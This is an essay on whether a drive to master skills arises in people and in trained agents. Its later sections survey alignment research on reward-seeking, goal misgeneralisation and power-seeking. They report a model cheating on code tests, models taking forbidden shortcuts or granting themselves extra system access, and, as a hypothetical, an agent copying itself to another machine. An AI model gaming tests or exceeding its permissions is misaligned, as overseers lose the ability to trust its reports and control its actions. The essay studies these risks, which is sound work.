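*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, run online with 382 adults. On each turn, a participant chose one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined which food they liked. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, both features mattered. In the fourth, the computer assigned the food at random, so participants could not learn to predict it.

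Everyone first made 15 guesses about each family and then had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. Both groups received $1 each for finishing, however well they did.

| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, given no goal |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
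| Second | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Hardest learnable | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Of the 186 people without a goal, 52 (28%) still mastered all three learnable families, even though the skill was useless and nobody was watching. Among the 196 who expected a test, 88 (45%) did. But as a group, the people with no goal favoured the easiest family, and those who wanted to learn spent more than a third of their time on the family that could not be learned.

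To find out what guided these choices, Ten and colleagues fitted a model to each person's turns. It gives every family a value

U = w₁ × success rate + w₂ × learning progress

where both quantities come from the person's last 15 guesses about that family. The weights w₁ and w₂ can be positive or negative. A model with both terms described people better than a model with only one, and it was the best model for 71% of those told to learn and 74% of the others.

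People with no goal tended to choose what they could already do (their average weight on success rate was 0.26), while people told to learn tended to choose what they got wrong (−0.23). The average weight on progress was positive in both groups but tiny, at 0.08 and 0.06, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6, so many people must have tended to avoid families on which they were improving. The experiment shows that progress affects people's choices, but not that people in general seek it.

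People who followed progress learned more. Ten and colleagues found that 64% of people whose choices depended mainly on progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of people who mainly sought out low success rates. The difference arose largely because people who sought difficulty kept choosing the random family, much as a robot rewarded for prediction errors would. The comparison cannot prove that following progress caused the better results, because the researchers inferred each person's strategy from the same choices that determined what they learned.

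### When adults and children move on

In an earlier experiment, adults could choose among 64 games, and how much they thought they were improving did not predict what they played next. They preferred new games and moved from easier ones to harder ones. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, point out that people may be poor judges of their own improvement, so the researchers measured improvement themselves. Their 55 adult participants played hide-and-seek with three characters, each of which hid behind a hedge in its own partly random pattern that sometimes shifted suddenly. Players were more likely to leave a character when their guesses about where it was hiding were no longer getting closer.

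In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues gave nearly the same game to 102 four-year-olds on a touchscreen. They could analyse the choices of 87, who received no reward for correct guesses. When these children switched characters, they tended to pick characters they had played with less and characters on which a computer model predicted they would improve more. The effect of predicted improvement was only just statistically significant. Each unit of it raised the odds of choosing a character by 42%, but the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 99%.

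The result is harder to interpret because the children, as a group, did not get better at the game. The model measures progress as the change in error from one guess to the next, so an unlucky guess followed by an ordinary one looks like learning. Children whose guesses improved over the session tended to leave a character when progress was low. The paper describes the others inconsistently, but its coefficients and discussion imply that they tended to leave when progress was high and to stay with familiar characters. Poli and colleagues suggest that familiar situations may attract some children because they feel in control there.

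None of these experiments made people give up much to practice. Ten and colleagues' participants had to complete 250 turns anyway, so the only drawback of studying a harder family was a few more wrong guesses. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reports three experiments, with 419 people, that varied how much time and effort it took to find something out. In the first, participants read trivia questions and were told they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer, which took about 3 or 12 seconds. They rated their curiosity at 3.53 out of 7 for the quick answers and 3.56 for the slow ones. In the later experiments, participants could skip the work, and they were less willing to pursue answers that took more effort, even though they were just as curious about them. The questions were about facts rather than skills, so time and effort may affect a drive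 to master something differently.

### Why evolution might reward play

An animal that knew which skills would keep it alive could practise them for that reason. Evolution would not need to make practice enjoyable. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, suggest what such enjoyment is for: what people learn while doing things for their own sake prepares them for practical problems that come up later. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested by simulation whether a reward for such activities could pay for itself. They looked for

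r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

Here h is everything an agent does in a lifetime of learning from the reward r, and F is its fitness, which stands for reproductive success. The average is over many different environments. The agent never sees F and learns only from r.

In one set of environments, an agent lived on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every function that did better than the best one rewarding only eating also penalised thirst, and the best penalty was small, about 0.04. With a much larger penalty, the agent drank so often that it ate too little.

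In another set of experiments, the food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat immediately, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 per step in most situations but only −0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore practiced opening boxes while they were empty, and already knew how to open them when food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had no reason to open boxes until food appeared, so it began learning to do so only halfway through its life.

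The later paper has a starker example, in which a simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, where the bird cannot see it. The bird plans ahead, but it wrongly assumes that what it sees now is all it needs to know, so it keeps expecting food where it found food before. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved at random ate 61. With the best reward function, which put a weight of 0.15 on eating and 0.99 on doing things it had not done recently, the bird ate 409.

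In each case, the extra reward makes up for something the agent lacks. The young box-opener cannot foresee that food will come, and the bird has a bad model of its world. Singh and colleagues cite an economic analysis by Samuelson and Swinkels, which similarly concludes that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but one without that understanding can do better if it also values steps along the way. Omohundro's chess robot improves itself because it can work out that doing so will win games. A terminal drive leads an animal to improve itself even when it cannot work out the benefit.

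These simulations explain a reward for play and exploration better than a reward for improvement. The search could choose only among rewards for hunger, thirst, the state of the boxes and how recently the bird had done something, none of which depends on whether the bird is getting better. The rewards that evolve also depend on the environment. In a newer simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), rewards for moving about evolved to be smaller where food was sparse or sometimes moved, and too much food stopped them from evolving at all.

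### When practice stops paying

The evolutionary function of a drive is the effect that made natural selection favour it. The function of a drive to master skills is presumably to prepare an animal for needs it cannot foresee, so learning one useless skill does not show that the drive is excessive. Suppose a young animal uses 1 unit of energy to learn each of ten skills, and one of them later gains it 20 units. The other nine skills were useless, but the animal still gained 10 units overall. The drive is excessive only when practice does more harm than good on average, either because the drive is too strong or because the animal's surroundings have changed.

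The simulations contain agents of the first kind. With some reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more than it did with the best one, and it often opened a box without stopping to eat.

A video game can offer hundreds of small challenges in order of difficulty and confirm each success at once, so players get a strong sense of competence from skills that are useful only in the game. Similarly, animals eagerly eat things that do nothing for their bodily needs. *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) reports four studies in which players who felt more competent and autonomous in a game enjoyed it more. These feelings were also associated with changes in well-being after playing. In a survey of an online community, competence, autonomy and relatedness each predicted enjoyment and future play independently of the other two.

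That independence supports the idea that competence matters, but it also means someone may play for hours because of their friends or the freedom to roam. Rogers (2015), in *The motivational pull of video game feedback, rules, and social interaction*, found that flexible rules made players feel competent, social elements made them feel connected, and both feelings led to enjoyment. Neither paper distinguishes feeling competent from improving. A player who repeats an easy level and one who struggles through a new one could both report high competence. Games can lead people to master useless skills, but showing that the drive no longer serves its function in games would also require measuring what the players gave up.

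The sacrifices people make to master a skill are clearer when they risk their health or livelihood. In 2017, Alex Honnold climbed El Capitan, a cliff about 900 metres high, without a rope. He had practised the route for a long time with one, and a slip would have killed him. A desire for status could explain the risk as well as a desire for mastery could, because a film crew recorded the climb and it made him famous. Status is a weaker explanation for Marcel Duchamp's choice to largely give up making art, which had made him famous, for chess in the 1920s. He became a chess master but never one of the world's best. He may still have loved playing more than improving, and a biography cannot show which motivated him more.

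An experiment could better distinguish the desire for mastery from the desire for status and from simple enjoyment by having people practice a skill that nobody else will ever hear about, and paying them more to stop than to continue. People who want status should take the money. People who simply enjoy the activity should continue even after they stop improving, while people who want mastery should quit at that point or ask for a harder version. Ten and colleagues' experiment was private, but it did not pay people to stop.

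Someone may also practise a skill in case it proves useful, like a person who learns first aid. This conscious reason differs from wanting mastery for its own sake, but the drive for mastery presumably evolved because it also prepared people for unknown needs.

The same ambiguity affects contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food they could get free. In 1963, Glen Jensen gave rats a dish of free food and a lever that delivered the same food, and many of them pressed the lever for part of their meal. Pigeons and many other species behave similarly, though domestic cats mostly take the free food. An animal that keeps trying the lever learns whether it still works, which would be useful if the dish ran out. Jensen's rats had also earned food from the lever before, so some may have pressed it from habit. Pressing a lever leaves little room for improvement, so a rat that still prefers it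 after hundreds of presses more likely enjoys having an effect than getting better. Harlow's monkeys are stronger evidence of a motive to master skills, since a mechanical puzzle takes time to learn and solving it brought them no food.

A drive that has become harmful can change. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024), simulated creatures that could revise their own rewards as they learned gave up a behaviour that had once earned reward but now endangered their survival. People may revise their drives in a similar way when they lose interest in a game that is ruining their sleep.

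### What holds people back

Boredom is one limit on people's motivation to master a skill. The adults playing hide-and-seek tended to leave when they stopped improving. Rewarding an agent for signed progress gives it the same limit, but rewarding it for success or difficulty does not.

Other needs probably limit people more. A person who practises the violin also gets hungry, misses friends and has to earn a living. Woodworth held that drives such as hunger interrupt activity rather than cause it, which fits a child who plays until dinner. Even the simulated bird had two rewards, and it would have ignored worms without the smaller one. An agent rewarded only for progress has no other need to interrupt it. Schmidhuber compared PowerPlay's curiosity with people who seek more power once they have met their basic needs, but in people those needs return several times a day.

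Memory limits how many goals people can pursue at once. In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) had people learn which key to press for each of six pictures. A correct answer earned either a point or an abstract image labelled as the goal. People learned from the images, so they can attach value to otherwise meaningless outcomes. But they learned less well from images than from points, and worse still as the number of different goal images rose from one to four. In a second experiment, they did better when one simple feature, such as colour, marked every goal image. A computer program can store thousands of goals exactly, although its neural network may lose the ability to reach them.

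Life is also short, and each person has to learn the violin from the beginning, whereas a developer can save a trained network, copy it, and continue from the same point years later. People can improve their tools and teaching methods but cannot yet enlarge their brains, while an artificial learner may run on more hardware next year.

Fatigue has no direct equivalent in a network. Training uses electricity and processors, but the developer pays for them, and the agent has no reason to economise unless its reward includes the cost. In Liquin's results, a higher price made people look for fewer answers without making them less curious, so they should look for more again if the price falls. This suggests that cost alone would be a weak limit on an agent, which would practise more whenever computing became cheaper.

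## Whether a reward for improving produces an agent that wants to improve

Rewarding an agent for progress does not guarantee that it will want to practise, in the sense of practising more whenever computing becomes cheaper. Suppose a robot's designers write a formula that rewards it for every rise in its hit rate at throwing. Training reinforces whatever the robot did before its hit rate rose, such as moving to a new target once it had mastered the old one. The trained robot may also have a goal, meaning something it will give up other things to get, and will find new ways of getting if the old way stops working. That goal could be to throw better or to stand in front of a new target, and the robot would behave the same way in training in either case.

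### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a trained agent will not generally pursue its reward. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As it does so, its network is probably tracking the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens its tendency to spot rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has no reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to pursue it.

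Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward does not necessarily produce agents that want reward. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Training can also favour agents that seek something that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as one that seeks reward. Many things accompany learning progress in this way. A robot's hit rate rises mostly on new targets and after a run of misses, so a robot rewarded for progress might come to seek novelty or difficulty instead.

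Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error in 2022 and called it goal misgeneralisation. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The program that Salib cites, which went on gathering keys it could not use, comes from the same work. That program may have come to value keys, or it may never have learned when to stop.

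A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its argument to methods that adjust a network directly according to the rewards its actions earn. Some agents instead use a model of the world to predict how much reward each plan will bring, then choose the best plan. Designers build these agents to pursue predicted reward, so if the reward is learning progress, the agents will pursue learning progress. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

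Competition between motives may also favour the motive to seek reward. A robot that likes new targets does well only where new targets bring progress, while one that works out what will raise its reward can do well in unfamiliar surroundings. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) argues that varied training should therefore favour general motives over a patchwork of narrow ones. But it adds that a patchwork may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward, and that training may end long before the best-performing motive becomes dominant.

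Turner's argument is harder to apply to language models. Training cannot strengthen a robot's thoughts about reward until it has some, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner did not analyse this case in 2022 and has since come to think reward-seeking is more likely, partly because of it. A reviewer of the essay, Olli Järviniemi, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on the tests meant to check its code. A model can learn that a trick works without caring about the reward it brings, so this may not be reward-seeking, even though it looks like pursuing reward at the expense of the task.

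### How a lasting drive could form

The simplest possibility is that the agent adopts the reward as a goal. If it came to value improvement itself, it would try to improve even at skills unlike any it had practised, and would keep doing so after its developers stopped rewarding progress. If it came to value the reward signal instead, a false reading of its progress would satisfy it as much as real progress.

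An agent could also acquire a habit of improving before it starts a task, even if nobody rewards progress. Suppose it trains ten times on each of 100 kinds of task, and practising first raises its score on all of them. Training then strengthens the habit of practising 1,000 times, compared with ten times for a trick that works on only one kind of task. *Physics of RL* (2026) formalises this advantage of generally useful patterns in a toy model. The advantage depends on whether learning from one task carries over to others.

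The agent may also have no lasting drive and instead work out each time whether practice is worthwhile, like Omohundro's chess robot. Such an agent would practise before a task that needed a new skill and start immediately on one that did not. If practice helped with every training task, this agent would look the same in training as one that practises out of habit. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that different motives can produce near-identical behaviour in training but radically different outcomes later.

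Reasoning can also turn into habit. Because reasoning takes time, training that favours quick decisions may favour an agent that practises without first working out why. The behavioral selection model describes a related process, in which an agent seeks reward only as a means to some other end. If reward and that other end never conflict in training, the agent never uses the part of its network that would put the other end first, and training may gradually erase that part. Similarly, an agent that at first practised in order to win could end up practising for no further reason. Reflection might reverse this, since an agent that noticed a pointless habit could try to drop it, but the model leaves out the effects of reflection.

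Designers can also make a means into an end by mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an agent that must pass through an intermediate state with a negative reward to reach a highly rewarding one, and then has a long wait before it can try again. Suppose the intermediate state is a step of practice with a reward of −1, the final state is a performance with a reward of 100, and the wait averages 98 steps. The agent then averages 99/100, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose its designers raise the reward for practice to 5 because practice leads to performances. An agent that goes on to perform now averages 1.05 per step, while one that practises forever gets 5 per step, which would be −1 under the original rewards.

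Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly confusing means with ends has this effect if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The result assumes that the agent maximises the reward it is given. A reward for signed progress would be safer here than a fixed bonus for practice, because the agent would stop earning it after mastering the skill.

### Power for power's sake

If almost every goal gives an agent a reason to improve itself, almost every capable agent might do so without having a separate drive to improve. Similarly, almost everyone who drives across a continent stops to buy petrol, but this does not show that they have a desire to buy petrol, and few would stop at the pumps in an electric car. Bostrom makes a similar complaint about the word "drive". An agent that can foresee when improvement will help does not need a drive to improve, but animals that could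 not foresee this apparently evolved one.

Turner argued in *Intrinsic power seeking* (2024) that training could produce a separate drive for power anyway. Many tasks require an agent to gain some power, such as money, access to a system or extra computing time. Training reinforces the actions that gain this power because they help complete the task. But an agent that wants power only for the task and one that also wants it for itself may take the same actions, in which case they would earn the same reward. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that some agents will seek power for its own sake. In a mild case, an agent would reserve slightly more computing time than it needs, just in case. In a dangerous case, it would copy itself to another machine for the same reason.

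Tarsney counts cognitive enhancement as a way to increase an agent's power, so Turner's argument should extend to self-improvement. If better tools and more practice helped with many training tasks, the agent might keep seeking them even when they no longer helped.

gwern doubts that this differs from ordinary instrumental reasoning. An agent that serves a huge number of unpredictable users will meet many surprises, so spare computing time is like insurance, which is usually wasted but still sensible to have. And every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and simply act, as a muscle contracts when told to. Turner's answer, which another reader relayed in paraphrase, is that the agent would not be carrying out part of a larger plan at all. It would just be seeking power. A further commenter suggests a compromise, in which the agent still seeks power as a means, but seeks too much of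 it because doing so has worked so often before.

These accounts make the same prediction whenever spare capacity might be useful. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to remove that possibility, for instance by giving an agent its last task and making sure it knows everything the task requires. If the agent still gave something up to gain extra ability, insurance would be a poor explanation.

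### Tests on current models

Psychologists use a similar test to tell habits from goal-directed actions in animals. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) explains that a heavily practised habit often continues after its outcome has lost its value, while a goal-directed action stops, as when an animal that is not hungry ignores food. The equivalent for an AI system would be to train it on a subgoal that leads to reward, change the task so that the subgoal no longer does, and see whether the system still pursues it. Langosco's experiment with surplus keys comes close to this test. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied it to self-improvement, or to have tested whether a trained agent prefers to improve when improving cannot help it.

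Some recent experiments have tested whether language models take power or resources that they don't need. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven kinds of office task, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model had to deal with a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could leave itself hidden notes for future sessions, a small way of improving its own later performance. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%.

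The most relevant comparison is between two versions that both permitted the shortcut:

| Version of the task | Shortcuts taken, of 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the official procedure could not succeed | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |

The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it was no longer useful. This fits case-by-case reasoning much better than a preference for resources or control. It is weaker evidence against habits, because nobody knows whether training had reinforced these particular shortcuts. Two Gemini models also accounted for about two thirds of the cases.

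Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked more directly for models that took more than they needed. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer, on 2,800 tasks in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven, also judged the records, checking for actions such as a model giving itself extra access. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. After correction for the judge's errors, the rate of such behavior ranged from 0 to 5.56% across the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate. It often treated the list of upcoming tasks as permission to start on them, so some of its apparent power-seeking was probably confusion.

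The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, but only 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Models that overreach mainly when struggling are more likely trying to finish the task than seeking power for its own sake. Similarly, when Azarm and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 that it would be shut down if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, it went back to repair earlier failures and said the threat was why. Newer models have overtaken those in both experiments, and no model in either had a chance to become more capable in general.

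Language models have something like preferences between tasks. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high ratings to explaining code and low ones to counting to a billion. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. None of the choices involved getting better at anything, and choosing one task over another had no downside for the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences recent language models show and what they will act to obtain. A model that says it would like to improve might therefore not try to.

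### Paying for useless practice

An experimenter could test for a drive to improve by seeing whether trained agents would give something up for practice that cannot help them. The agents' network weights would have to stay fixed during the test, because otherwise the test would train the agents. They would therefore need a memory that lets them improve within an episode, like the one in DeepMind's AdA.

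In training, each agent could practise any of 20 skills before attempting a task. Half of the agents would earn reward only for the task, and the other half would also earn reward for signed progress. Within each half, practice would usually help with the task for some agents and never help for others. All the agents would start from the same weights and train for the same length of time. Those that chose to practise less would get compulsory sessions, so differences in skill could not explain the results. A meter would show every agent its measured progress.

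For the test, an agent would enter a final round, which it had learned to recognise as the last. The task would pay 100 points and require only throwing, which the agent had already mastered. It could first spend 10 points on one of three sessions, each of which it had tried free of charge:

- **Familiar practice** would improve its stacking in the usual way.
- **A demonstration** would improve its stacking by a method it had never met in training.
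- **A false reading** would raise the meter but teach it nothing.

The possible results of training predict different choices:

| What the agent has learned | Familiar practice | Demonstration | False reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| To want improvement | Pays | Pays | Declines |
| To want the reward signal | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A habit of practising first | Pays | Declines | Pays if it resembles practice |
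| To judge each case | Declines | Declines | Declines |

If rewarding progress creates a desire to improve, only the agents rewarded for progress should give something up for the demonstration. Turner's 2022 argument allows for a mixed result, in which some agents seek new skills, some seek the meter and some seek neither, so the experimenter would need to train perhaps ten agents in each group.

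The agents that usually benefited from practice but never earned reward for progress would test the argument from 2024. If Turner is right, some of them should give up points for useless stacking lessons. On gwern's account, they will decline once they know the lessons cannot help. Raising the number of points required from 1 to 50 would show how strong any preference was. An agent that was merely biased towards practice might give up 1 point but probably not 50.

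The same experiment would be harder to run on a language model. The experimenter could use unfamiliar programming languages as the skills, but could not just tell the model that practice was pointless, because Nahum and colleagues found that models put less effort into a task when its prompt called their effort futile. The model would have to learn from experience that practice did not help. It might also recognise that it was being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Language models have also read many stories about machines that improve themselves, so the experimenter would have to make the same offers before training to measure any preference the model already had.
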